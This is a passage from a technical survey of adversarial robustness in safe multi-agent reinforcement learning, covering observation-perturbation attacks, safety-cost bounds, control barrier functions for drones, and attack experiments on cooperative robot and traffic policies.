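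At the optimum, any increase in the expected cost violates the constraint. A designer who wants a safety margin has to train with a stricter threshold than required and accept a lower reward.

Liu and colleagues also prove that neither attacker gains by randomising. Their proof, like the one for the worst adversary above, uses a decision process in which the attacker's actions are the false states. Computing the exact attacker is harder, so the practical versions use a critic, a neural network that estimates the future reward or safety cost of an action, and move the observation within the ball in the direction that raises the estimate. The critic calculates this estimate as if the agent will act on true observations from the next step onwards. The practical attacker therefore does not plan for later attacks, and a policy that withstands it may still fail against an attacker that plans several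 steps ahead.

### The worst opponent for reward and the worst for safety

Safe policies are usually trained on one score, the sum of the reward and a weighted safety term. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, explain that training against a single opponent that minimises this score can fail, because the opponent that causes the lowest reward may not be the one that causes the lowest safety score. Their opponent changes the motion of the system instead of the observations, as when surrounding drivers react to a car that merges into their lane. The car maximises the lowest reward that any opponent can cause, while keeping the lowest safety score that any opponent can cause above a floor b.

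Some invented totals for one merging policy illustrate this. The safety score must be at least 5, and a higher score is safer.

| Other driver | Reward | Safety score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the lane from the start | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Darts into the gap at the last moment | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Hesitates | 5 | 6 | 11 |

With equal weights, the hesitating driver is the opponent that minimises the sum, and the policy looks safe with a score of 6. The darting driver, who lowers the score to 2, never appears in training. The method does not correct this, because it lowers the safety weight as long as the constraint appears satisfied. With a lower weight, the minimising opponent becomes the driver who blocks the lane, and the car is even safer against that driver.

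Ganguly and colleagues replace the weighted sum with

reward − λ · max(0, b − safety score),

where λ is a large fixed number. A safe outcome carries no penalty, so the opponent cannot trade surplus safety against reward. With λ = 10 the three drivers give 2, −20 and 5, and the minimising opponent is now the dangerous one. In this example any λ above about 2.7 is enough. For their learning algorithm they prove that the total violation over T episodes grows more slowly than T, so the average violation tends to zero. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and a learned model with reliable error bars, and it allows violations along the way.

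The argument about two minima does not depend on how the opponent interferes, so it also applies when the opponent falsifies observations. A test with one attacker who minimises reward, or a mixture of reward and safety, can miss the attacker who reduces safety the most.

### Victims and teammates

In a team, one agent's false observation also changes what the others should do. Zhu and colleagues describe two such effects and define both using a critic for the team's safety cost, which is the sum of the agents' costs.

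Several compromised agents together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. For example, suppose two drones are 3 metres apart and must stay at least 2 metres apart, and false observations can move each of them 0.6 metres towards the other. Moving one drone leaves them 2.4 metres apart at zero safety cost, but moving both leaves them 1.8 metres apart, which violates the constraint. An attacker who tests one drone at a time therefore finds no reason to move either. Zhu and colleagues call the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects non-separable safety coupling. They prove that when this difference is not negative, planning all the compromised agents' actions jointly is at least as good for the attacker as planning them separately.

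The second effect, which Zhu and colleagues call cooperative resistance, helps the defender. If one compromised drone moves 1.2 metres towards an honest neighbour, the neighbour can restore a separation of 2.1 metres by backing away 0.3 metres. Zhu and colleagues prove that when the team is exactly at its safety limit and the honest agents' actions can affect the safety cost, those agents have a response to small deviations that cancels the increase in cost to first order. The lemma shows only that this response exists, and an honest drone with a fixed policy may not make it in time.

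The attack of Zhu and colleagues contains a small game between the compromised agents and the honest ones. It first searches for the compromised agents' actions that leave the critic's estimate highest after the honest agents make their best correction, with an L2 limit on how far each honest agent can change its action. It then searches for observations within the budget that make the compromised policies output those actions. The correction can also hide the attack, because the team's total reward holds steady if the compromised agents gain more reward than their teammates lose by compensating.

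### How much one false observation can cost

Liu and colleagues derive a limit on the harm an attacker can do, which nothing above provides. They do so for one agent, first considering an attacker who falsifies a single observation and then stops.

The policy is assumed to be random, with action probabilities that change gradually with the observation. The change is measured by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. For example, if a drone's probability of holding its speed falls from 0.9 to 0.85 and its probability of accelerating rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the distance is 0.05. This distance is at most L times the size of the shift in the observation, where L is the Lipschitz constant, so it is at most Lε for any shift within the budget ε.

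Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted safety cost of taking action a in state s and acting on true observations afterwards. The false observation ν(s) changes only the action probabilities, so it raises the expected cost by

Σₐ [ π(a | ν(s)) − π(a | s) ] · Q(s, a).

The absolute changes in the bracket add up to at most 2Lε. The largest possible Q has two parts. Let C be the highest safety cost in any one step, and let p be the highest probability, over all actions, that the next step leads to an unsafe state. The immediate cost is then at most pC on average. The later costs are at most γC + γ²C + … = γC/(1 − γ), even if the agent is unsafe in every later step. Together these give the one-step bound:

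increase in safety cost ≤ 2LεC · ( p + γ/(1 − γ) ).

With L = C = 1, γ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bracket is 0.1 + 9 = 9.1 and the bound is 0.91. The bound holds for any p-norm as long as L and ε use the same norm, so it applies to an L2 ball.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the term p that a safe policy should keep the agent far from unsafe states. This is sensible advice, but following it barely lowers the bound. If the agent stays far enough away that p falls from 0.1 to 0, the bound only drops from 0.91 to 0.90, because nearly all of it comes from the assumption that everything may go wrong later.

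They call the bound tight because it vanishes when ε or L is zero, but this shows only that it is correct for a harmless attacker. No real attacker can reach it. The probabilities that rise in the formula above gain at most Lε in total, and those that fall lose the same amount. Since Q is never negative, the increase is at most Lε times the largest Q, which is half the published bound. This refinement, which is not in the paper, would lower 0.91 to about 0.46.

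### From one agent to m

Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to m compromised agents, each with its own budget ε:

increase in safety cost ≤ 2m²εL · c · ( p + γ/(1 − γ) ).

Here L is the largest Lipschitz constant among the agents' policies, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state under any joint action. The constant c replaces C and describes the influence of a single agent. The assumption is that changing one agent's action, while the others keep theirs, changes the team's future safety cost by at most c · (p + γ/(1 − γ)).

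The square comes from multiplying two quantities that each grow with m. The agents choose their actions independently, so the total variation distance of the joint policy is at most the sum of the individual distances, or mLε. The future cost can change by at most m times the influence of a single agent, because the m actions can be replaced one at a time.

With c = 1 and the other values as before, the bound is 0.91 for one compromised agent. Doubling ε raises it to 1.82, while doubling m instead raises it to 3.64. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that compromising more agents may do more harm than making larger perturbations.

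Their paper has no separate bound for a joint L2 budget, but the proof needs only one change to give one. Let εᵢ be the length of the shift for agent i, with ε₁² + … + ε_m² ≤ ε². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

ε₁ + … + ε_m ≤ √m · √(ε₁² + … + ε_m²) ≤ √m · ε.

The distance for the joint policy is then at most √m · Lε instead of mLε. The variation in future cost still contributes a factor of m, so the m² in the bound becomes m^1.5. With two compromised agents, the bound falls from 3.64 to 2.57.

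The same assumptions support an even tighter upper bound, which Zhu and colleagues do not derive. It comes from falsifying the agents' observations one agent at a time, starting with the unattacked team. At each stage, only one agent's action probabilities change, by a distance of at most Lε, and only that agent's influence on the future cost matters. Each stage therefore adds at most 2εL · c · (p + γ/(1 − γ)), so the total after m stages is at most m times this amount instead of m² times. With a joint budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz step replaces m with √m.

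| Compromised agents | Published bound (m²) | Joint budget (m^1.5) | One at a time (m) | One at a time, joint budget (√m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 3.64 | 2.57 | 1.82 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 8.19 | 4.73 | 2.73 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 14.56 | 7.28 | 3.64 | 1.82 |

The last two columns grow at the same rates as the first-order losses for equally sensitive agents in the previous section. The m² in the theorem therefore comes from the method of proof and gives no reason to expect harm to grow with the square of the number of victims. Doubling m has the same effect on the lower bound as doubling ε. The coupling between agents does not contradict this, because the assumption about single-agent influence must already hold for every combination of the other agents' actions. In the two-drone example, c must be large enough to cover the case where the other drone has already moved.

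### Attacks that last a whole episode

An attacker who falsifies every observation does harm at each step and also steers the team into states it would not normally visit. Both papers use an inequality from earlier work on constrained policy optimisation to account for this. If the unattacked team satisfies the threshold κ, the episodic bound of Zhu and colleagues is

cost under attack ≤ κ + 2m²εLc · ( 1/(1 − γ) + 2γmεL/(1 − γ)² ) · ( p + γ/(1 − γ) ),

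where p is now the largest value over all states. The term 1/(1 − γ) adds up the one-step harm over the episode with discounting. The next term, which contains another mε, allows for the shift in the states that the team visits.

For one agent and the same numbers as before, the increase over κ is 0.91 × (10 + 9) = 17.3. The second term contains 2γLε in Zhu and colleagues' bound with m = 1, but 4γLε in Liu and colleagues' bound, which is therefore 25.5. The line before that bound in Liu and colleagues' proof already supports the smaller factor.

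An appendix by Zhu and colleagues contains a better bound. It considers an attacker who stops after K steps, and writes the extra cost as the discounted sum of the harm at each attacked step, averaged over the states that the team actually visits under attack. As the one-step bound holds in every state, no extra term for unusual states is necessary. The increase is at most

one-step bound × (1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ).

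For one agent, this gives 0.91 after one step, 3.73 after five, 5.93 after ten and 9.1 if the attack never ends. The main theorem gives 17.3 for an endless attack, so its second term is unnecessary.

### When the bounds stop being informative

A bound on harm is useless if it exceeds the maximum possible harm. If the safety cost per step is at most C, the discounted total is at most C/(1 − γ), which is 10 for C = 1 and γ = 0.9. The episodic bounds of 17.3 and 25.5 exceed this maximum, even with only one agent under attack and its action probabilities shifting by at most 0.05. With four compromised agents, even the published one-step bound of 14.56 exceeds it.

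The next table gives the largest ε at which each bound on the increase stays below the ceiling during an endless attack. It uses L = c = C = 1, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, where C now limits the whole team's cost per step.

| Compromised agents | Main episodic theorem | Appendix bound | One agent at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.014 |

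Longer planning horizons make this worse. Raising γ to 0.99 gives distant costs more weight, and the largest ε at which the appendix bound is informative for one agent falls from 0.055 to 0.005.

A designer usually needs a bound far below the ceiling. Suppose the threshold on the expected cost is 0.1, the unattacked drone never causes a violation, and L is 1 per metre. The appendix bound for an endless attack on one agent is 182ε, which guarantees the threshold only up to ε = 0.00055 metres, about half a millimetre. Removing the unnecessary factor of 2 extends this to about one millimetre. The episodic theorems as published give no guarantee for any budget above zero, because they add a positive amount to κ, the threshold itself. To get a guarantee, the designer has to replace κ with the policy's actual cost without an attack. For the optimal policies of Liu and colleagues, that cost equals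 κ, so there is still no guarantee for any budget above zero.

Another difficulty is that L measures changes in the probabilities of actions, not how much the actions themselves change. Suppose a drone's speed command follows a normal distribution whose mean, as in the earlier example, shifts by 2 metres per second for each metre of error in a neighbour's reported position. L is about 1.6 per metre if the standard deviation is 0.5 metres per second, but about 16 per metre if it is 0.05, even though the mean command responds in the same way. The bound therefore gets worse as the policy becomes less random. If the policy has no randomness at all, any change in the command, however small, gives the maximum total variation distance of 1, so no finite L exists unless the command is constant.

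## Control theory: safety margins against a bounded disturbance

The bounds in the previous section assume almost nothing about how a drone moves, which is one reason they stop being useful at budgets of about a millimetre. A designer who knows the equations of motion can calculate much more practical margins. Control theorists often do this for physical disturbances, where the wind or an attacker pushes the drone itself. The budget ε then limits a velocity or an acceleration instead of a distance.

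### Barrier functions from the beginning

Many vehicles obey an equation of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the motion without any command, and g(x)u is the effect of the command u. The barrier function h is, as before, non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a drone beside a no-fly zone, h can be the distance to the edge of the zone in metres.

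Early work on barrier functions did not let h decrease at all, as Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) explain in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. Under that rule, a drone 10 kilometres from the zone could not fly one metre closer. The version now in use is

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is again an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = kh with k = 0.5 per second, the drone may approach at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away and at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away. At the edge it may not approach at all. If some available command satisfies the condition in every safe state, h is a control barrier function, and a suitably smooth controller that always picks such a command keeps the drone in the safe set.

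Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, describe the usual way to apply the barrier condition. A controller designed without regard to safety proposes a command, and a filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. Finding that command is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times per second because ḣ is linear in u. The filter can also include progress towards the goal as a soft constraint, which it may relax at a penalty. Xu and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where a car holds its set speed until it meets a slower car, then slows to keep its distance.

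### The worst push

A physical disturbance w adds a term to the equation of motion:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u + w, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ ε.

It changes ḣ by ∇h · w, which is −ε‖∇h‖₂ at worst, by the same argument as for a shift in the state. The controller does not know w in advance, so its command must satisfy the tightened condition

∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u) − ε‖∇h‖₂ ≥ −α(h).

For an L∞ budget, ‖∇h‖₁ replaces ‖∇h‖₂, as before.

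Garg and colleagues use this L2 term and add a similar one for disturbances that enter through the motors. They also give a version that uses the largest value of ‖∇h‖₂ anywhere. It is easier to compute, but its margin is unnecessarily large wherever the gradient is smaller.

Near the no-fly zone, ‖∇h‖₂ is 1, because h changes by one metre for each metre the drone moves towards the edge. In a wind of up to 1 metre per second, the drone may command an approach speed of at most 0.5h − 1 metres per second. This limit is 4 metres per second when the drone is 10 metres from the edge, and zero at 2 metres. Closer than that, the drone must command a retreat, even in still air.

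### Two drones: top speed against the budget

Consider two drones that command their own velocities, so ṗᵢ = uᵢ + wᵢ, and have to stay at least d apart. Let

h = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖₂² − d².

Its rate of change is

ḣ = 2(pᵢ − pⱼ) · (uᵢ − uⱼ + wᵢ − wⱼ).

At the boundary the drones are exactly d apart, h is zero, and ḣ must not be negative. The best they can do is fly directly away from each other at their top speed v, which contributes 4dv to ḣ. With a per-agent budget, the attacker pushes each drone towards the other at speed ε, which contributes −4dε. The guarantee is therefore feasible only if

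v ≥ ε.

With a joint budget, the whole gradient has length 2√2·d, so the attacker can subtract only 2√2·dε and the drones need v ≥ ε/√2.

If v is below this limit, no controller can guarantee safety indefinitely, though starting the drones further apart can protect a short flight. For example, if the top speed is 5 metres per second and the attacker can push each drone at 6, the attacker can make the drones close at 2 metres per second or more, whatever they command. An extra 100 metres of separation then lasts at most 50 seconds.

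Larger teams may need more speed. Suppose n drones are in a straight row, each exactly d from the next. To protect every gap, each drone must command a velocity along the row at least 2ε greater than that of the drone behind it. The commands of the two end drones must therefore differ by at least 2(n − 1)ε, and they can differ by at most 2v, when those drones fly in opposite directions at top speed. The row is safe only if v ≥ (n − 1)ε, so four drones need three times the speed that two do. A looser formation avoids this requirement, but the tight row still counts as safe under the pairwise barrier functions, so the designer has to exclude it separately.

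### Drones that command acceleration

Real drones cannot change velocity instantly. If the motors control acceleration, the command affects the distance to an obstacle only through the velocity, so a barrier function based on distance alone does not work.

Garg and colleagues construct a barrier function that also depends on the speed of approach. In the simplest case, where the drone can always brake at a rate of at least a, their formula reduces to a stopping distance:

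distance to the edge ≥ (s + ε)² / (2a),

where s is the approach speed and ε is the largest velocity that the wind can add. A drone that approaches at 4 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 4 metres in still air and 6.25 metres when the wind can add 1 metre per second. If an injected force also takes 0.5 metres per second squared off its braking, it needs 8.3 metres.

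If the attacker's force can cancel the braking completely, no distance is enough. So the comparison is now between the drone's available acceleration and the acceleration the attacker can cause, rather than between top speed and budget.

### If the controller ignores the disturbance

A controller designed without the extra term still has some protection, because the ordinary barrier condition can also apply outside the safe set. Outside the set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and the condition forces h to rise. Xu and colleagues prove that a system pushed out of the safe set therefore returns towards it.

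For a persistent disturbance that is small enough, they prove a weaker guarantee. The system tends towards the enlarged set

h(x) ≥ −γ(ε),

where γ is an increasing function and ε is the largest Euclidean length of the disturbance at any time. The disturbance at each instant therefore lies in an L2 ball.

The theorem does not specify γ, but it is easy to work out for the no-fly zone. Without the extra term, a wind of 1 metre per second can make ḣ as low as −0.5h − 1. This is zero at h = −2, so the wind can push the drone at most 2 metres into the zone. In general the intrusion is at most ε/k. A designer who knows ε can move the zone's edge outwards by that distance, so that the enlarged set coincides with the original safe set. The drone still needs a top speed of at least ε to resist the wind.

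Xu and colleagues also show that the original set remains safe if the disturbance shrinks to zero as the system approaches the boundary from outside. This may describe some modelling errors, but an attacker would have no reason to weaken the disturbance where it does the most harm.

### When the observations are wrong

False observations call for a different kind of margin, such as the one in Dean and colleagues' measurement-robust condition or the extra spacing in the earlier example with the gap. Even slow drones can keep a larger distance, but resisting a physical push also requires enough speed.

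Garg and colleagues combine both errors, and illustrate their approach with four simulated marine vehicles that face currents and navigation errors. They assume that the estimated state stays within a Euclidean distance ε of the true one, and require the estimate to start where h is at least lε, where l is the Lipschitz constant of h. They also assume that the estimate follows the vehicle's undisturbed equations of motion. An attacker can break this second assumption by making the false position jump from one moment to the next, even if every false position is within the budget.

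Such an attacker can also make a physical push more effective. Suppose two drones are 2 metres apart and the attacker can shift their reported relative position by 1 metre. The reported direction from one drone to the other can be wrong by up to 30 degrees. If the drones fly apart along a line that is wrong by 30 degrees, only 87 per cent of their speed increases the distance between them. To withstand a physical budget of ε, they need a top speed of 1.15ε instead of ε.

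### Pursuers and a barrier measured in seconds

In pursuit, the threat comes from another aircraft's commands. In *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) measure danger as the shortest time in which a pursuer, within its speed and acceleration limits, could reach a drone that keeps flying straight. Their barrier function is this time minus a threshold τ_c that the designer chooses, so two aircraft that are close together but flying apart can still count as safe.

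The theorem allows any pursuer command within those limits and any process noise from a bounded set, which could be an L2 ball. It subtracts the worst case of each from the barrier condition. The drones then stay safe as long as the filter can find a command that satisfies the tightened condition. The guarantee also requires accurate knowledge of the states and dynamics, and a collision time that varies smoothly with the drone's position and velocity.

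This guarantee does not cover the controller that the paper tests. The exact time takes too much computation to find in flight, so Barthel Sorensen and colleagues assume that the pursuer follows one steering rule and train a neural network to predict the resulting collision time. If the network overestimates that time, which it can, the filter reacts too late. They suggest training the network never to overestimate, which would restore a guarantee, but only against a pursuer that follows that steering rule.

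In simulation, eight drones flew between random waypoints for 50,000 seconds, either alone or with three pursuers whose top speed was 0.9 or 1.5 times that of the drones. The comparison method was a barrier function based on distance.

| | No pursuers | Slower pursuers | Faster pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Collisions per 100 seconds* | | | |
| No filter | 0.170 | 5.10 | 6.69 |
| Distance barrier | 0.034 | 0.240 | 5.08 |
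| Time barrier | 0.012 | 0.100 | 2.54 |
| *Waypoints per drone per 100 seconds* | | | |
| No filter | 2.19 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Distance barrier | 0.677 | 1.31 | 0.656 |
| Time barrier | 1.99 | 2.41 | 1.27 |

Both filters work well against slower pursuers but much less well against faster ones. With the time barrier, collisions are about 25 times as frequent against the faster pursuers as against the slower ones, while without a filter the increase is less than a third. This fits the comparison of top speed and budget above, although two pursuer speeds are too few to locate a threshold. Even without pursuers, about six collisions occur over the whole simulation with the time barrier.

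The advantage of the time barrier also depends on the mission. When the eight drones flew in formation, the distance barrier prevented every collision with slower pursuers, while the time barrier allowed 0.028 collisions per 100 seconds. With faster pursuers, the rate was 5.14 for the distance barrier and 4.67 for the time barrier.

The simulated noise stays within a box, like the false observations in Zongo and colleagues' traffic model. The state combines kilometres, radians and kilometres per second, so the radius of the L2 ball inside the box has no clear physical meaning.

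### Rogue members of the team

*Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Usevitch, 2026) considers a team in which rogue agents, limited only by their own motors, deliberately try to cause a safety violation. The honest agents know the full state and which agents are rogue, and they assume that each rogue agent chooses its most harmful command.

Usevitch uses a matrix barrier function, which replaces the single number h with a symmetric matrix H(x). The state is safe if H(x) has no negative eigenvalues. One matrix can combine several constraints, such as keeping a distance from each neighbour.

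The theorem also accounts for the delay between measurements. The computer measures the state at intervals of Δt and holds each command until the next measurement. If measurements are a tenth of a second apart, two drones closing at 10 metres per second get a metre closer between them. To allow for such movement, the barrier condition must hold with an extra margin at each measurement. This margin is the product of Δt, a limit on how fast the team's joint state can move, and a limit on how fast the barrier condition can change with the state. The joint state of N identical drones can move √N times as fast as the state of one, so larger teams may need a larger margin or more frequent measurements.

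The team stays safe if the honest agents can always find a command that satisfies the condition with this margin. With one honest drone and one rogue drone at the boundary, the honest drone must be faster than the rogue by enough to cover the margin.

One weakness of the paper is its definition of the most harmful command. When safety is measured by a single number h, the worst command is the one that lowers h fastest, and a defence against it also covers every milder command. Matrices cannot always be ranked this way, so there may be no single worst command. For example, a rogue drone between two honest ones can fly towards either but not both, and the definition does not determine which command the honest drones should prepare for. The paper reports no simulations or experiments.

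### The largest set that a controller can protect

A hand-made barrier function may protect only some of the states from which safety is possible. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect all of them. Its maximal robust safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever, whatever the disturbance does within its bounds. For the two velocity-controlled drones, this set contains every separation of at least d when v ≥ ε, and is empty when v < ε.

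The set comes from a game between the controller and the disturbance. Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is negative after a failure. The value of the game satisfies

V(x) = min{ m(x), max over u, min over w, of V(next state) }.

V(x) is therefore the smallest margin that the controller can guarantee from now on when the disturbance can depend on the command. Oh and colleagues prove that V is a valid barrier function in discrete time, and that a filter based on it always has a safe command available if the system starts in the maximal set. The result holds for any bounded disturbance set, including L2 balls.

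Computing V exactly is impractical for robots with many state variables. Oh and colleagues instead train one neural network to control the robot, another to disturb it, and a third to estimate the safety value of each pair of control and disturbance actions. Training requires only a simulator, not equations of motion. But the method loses the full guarantee, because the learned disturbance is at best a local worst case and the value estimate is approximate.

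They tested the method on two single-agent systems:

- A pendulum has to stay within 60 degrees of upright while a horizontal force of up to 2 units disturbs it. With a single force, the L2 and L∞ balls are the same. The learned safe set nearly matched the maximal one, which this small system allowed them to compute on a grid. All 20 trajectories that started near the edge of the learned set remained safe.
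- A simulated four-legged robot has 36 state variables and faces a force of up to 50 newtons, in any direction and at any point on its torso. The limit on the force itself is an L2 ball. In 50 trials, the robot avoided failure every time with the new filter, in 38 per cent of trials with a filter that intervenes only at the last moment, and in 16 per cent without a filter.

Fifty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The robot faced only one learned disturbance policy, which the new filter also uses to predict the worst force. Both tests used a single budget, so they do not show how the safe rate would fall under a stronger push. In a team, the state grows with every agent, which makes V harder to learn.

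### What a larger budget costs

A larger ε makes the filter intervene earlier. With k = 0.5 per second, a drone heading for the no-fly zone at 3 metres per second must start slowing down 6 metres from the edge if ε is 0, 8 metres if ε is 1 metre per second, and 10 metres if ε is 2. With a larger ε, the drone slows down earlier even on calm days, because the controller is designed for the worst push.

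For two velocity-controlled drones with d = 2 metres and a per-agent budget, the tightened condition stops them from approaching further, even in still air, at a separation of

2ε/k + √(d² + 4ε²/k²).

In metres, this gives:

| ε (metres per second) | k = 0.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.24 | 2.27 |
| 0.5 | 4.83 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 8.47 | 3.24 |

Raising k recovers most of the lost space, but it lets the drones approach faster and makes them brake later and harder. Raising k also increases the margin in Usevitch's theorem for delays between measurements.

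Extra separation can cause deadlock, where the drones are safe but never reach their goals. Chandra, Zinage and colleagues (2023), in *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, study robots that meet at doorways and corridor crossings. They attribute deadlocks to symmetry, where two identical robots arrive together and nothing determines which goes first. They list an earlier barrier-function method as free of collisions but not of deadlocks. Random nudges can break the symmetry but make the paths longer. Their own method adjusts the robots' speeds in advance so that one passes first.

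A larger ε can create a deadlock where there was none before. If an opening lets two drones fly through 3 metres apart, they can pass side by side at ε = 0. At ε = 0.25 and k = 0.5 they need 3.24 metres between them, so they have to take turns, and two identical drones that arrive together may both wait.

In other cases the filter may find no command. A drone with neighbours on both sides cannot move away from one without approaching the other, and a larger ε requires it to retreat faster from each. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues warn that limits on the commands can make their program infeasible near the edge of the safe set, and they leave open how large τ_c must be to prevent this. When the program is infeasible, the designer has to specify a fallback, such as braking as hard as possible, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

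## Attack experiments: how safety degrades as the budget grows

The margins above require equations of motion, and the bounds from game theory require a Lipschitz constant. A designer who has neither for a trained neural network can still attack the network in simulation and count the violations. This gives a lower limit on the worst case. If one attacker with budget ε raises the safety cost by 20, the worst attacker with the same budget raises it by at least 20, possibly much more.

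### Early attacks on teams

The first experiments on teams measured lost games and reward, not safety. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lin and colleagues falsified a single agent's observations in the strategy game StarCraft, and its team's win rate fell from 98.9 per cent to zero. The attacked agent tended to leave its team at the start and hide until the others were almost defeated. It behaved much as it did when the attacker chose its actions directly, even though the attacker had changed only its observations.

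Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, attacked simulated robots in which each leg or joint is a separate agent. Their attack, c-MBA, uses a learned model of the robot's motion to find false observations that lead towards a failure state, such as a fall. With one compromised leg on a four-legged robot and an L∞ budget of 0.05, it reduced the team's reward by 66 per cent more than an adapted version of Lin and colleagues' attack did, and by about nine times as much as uniform random noise did. The attack worked about as well with a crude model trained briefly on a fifth of the data.

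Pham and colleagues also used L1 budgets, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. The L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball of the same radius, so an L2 attacker can make the same attacks without multiplying the budget by √d. On a running robot with six agents and an L1 budget of 1.0, c-MBA reduced the reward by up to 42 per cent more than uniform noise.

### Attacks that raise the safety cost

Zhu and colleagues measured the safety cost itself, in three simulations with six agents each:

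- The agents control the joints of a running robot, and the cost rises by 1 at every step in which the robot is too close to a moving obstacle.
- The agents control two robotic hands that turn two objects, and the cost rises by 1 at every step in which one particular finger is outside its permitted range of motion.
- The agents are cars at a junction without traffic lights, and the cost rises as nearby cars come closer in time to a collision.

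The experiments use policies trained with four methods. MAPPO-Lag and HASAC-Lag penalise violations with an adjustable weight. MACPO restricts each policy update to keep the policy's estimated cost within the limit. WCMASAC limits the average cost over the worst outcomes rather than over all outcomes.

Each policy then faced several attackers with the same L∞ budget. The simplest adds random noise, and another changes the victims' actions as much as possible, regardless of the consequences. Two more are Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost and maximum-reward attackers. The last two are Zhu and colleagues' cost-guided and reward-guided attackers, which plan the victims' actions jointly and account for corrections by the honest agents.

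The table gives the mean safety cost per episode on the hand task at ε = 0.06, with the reported spreads.

| Training method | No attack | Cost-guided, 1 agent | Cost-guided, 2 agents | Cost-guided, 3 agents | Random noise, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 ± 4.3 | 10.7 ± 5.6 | 21.4 ± 9.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 ± 4.4 | 18.8 ± 8.6 | 26.3 ± 12.7 | 8.1 ± 3.4 |
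| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 ± 10.4 | 43.1 ± 11.8 | 46.8 ± 11.5 | 46.9 ± 14.4 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 ± 34.8 | 126.4 ± 40.8 | 129.8 ± 41.5 | 128.8 ± 45.9 |

The difference between random noise and a deliberate attack is clearest for the MAPPO-Lag policy. It had no violations without an attack or under random noise, but the cost-guided attack raised its mean cost to 21.4. The loss of safety did not show in the task reward. With three compromised agents, the mean reward was 626.6 ± 37.3 for MAPPO-Lag (618.7 without an attack), 634.9 ± 37.5 for WCMASAC (632.9), and 537.6 ± 67.2 for MACPO (526.3).

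For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise on three agents raised the cost as much as the cost-guided attack did, so these two policies are fragile even without an intelligent opponent. Noise lowered their mean reward by about 30 to 40 points, while the attack raised it slightly. But the spread in reward was around 50 points, so an operator would need many episodes to notice the drop. Zhu and colleagues report statistical tests comparing their attack only with the two attackers of Liu and colleagues, not with noise. On MACPO with three compromised agents, the cost was 7.2 higher under their cost-guided attack than under the maximum-cost attack (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 10.8).

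Training against the worst outcomes gave WCMASAC no obvious protection. Compromising three agents raised its cost by 19.1, compared with 19.9 for HASAC-Lag. This is plausible, because the bad outcomes in WCMASAC's training arose by chance while the agents' observations were accurate.

The most harmful attack objective depended on the task. On the running robot, at ε = 0.08, the reward-guided attack raised the safety cost more than any other attack for all four training methods. Liu and colleagues' argument about tempting policies may explain this, since a robot that runs faster for more reward may also incur a higher safety cost. A tester who tried only the cost-guided attack would have underestimated the danger.

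At the junction, Zhu and colleagues compromised one car and varied how much correction by the honest cars the attack accounts for. Accounting for a moderate amount did the most harm. In the more dangerous episodes, the agents' actions changed more from one step to the next, which suggests the honest cars were trying to compensate.

### When a larger budget does no more harm

On the hand task with WCMASAC, attacks were strongest at ε between 0.04 and 0.06 when one agent was compromised, and at around 0.06 when two or three were. On the running robot with MACPO, above ε = 0.04, reward and cost only fluctuated. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a larger budget does not always strengthen the attack.

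The upper bound on harm in a single step is proportional to the budget ε, but the measured harm can stay flat or fall as ε grows without contradicting the theorem. If it falls, the attack missed the worst case at the larger budget, because an attacker with a budget of 0.08 can always repeat what worked at 0.06.

One possible reason is saturation. The attack chooses the victims' target actions without regard to ε, and the budget only determines how closely false observations can make the victims' actions match those targets. Once the match is exact, a larger budget doesn't help the attacker unless the attack picks better targets.

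Imperfect optimisation is another possible explanation. The search follows gradients, so it can stop at a shift that is worse for the team than nearby shifts but not the worst the budget allows. The critic may also misjudge actions that were rare in training. Longer searches did not help the attack much. For MACPO with two compromised agents, the mean cost was 119.4 with a short search, 126.4 with the usual one and 125.7 with a longer one. This suggests that the critic or the choice of targets limits the attack more than computing time does, although a longer search from the same starting point can get stuck in the same place.

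Differences between neighbouring budgets may also be chance, given spreads as large as 41.5.

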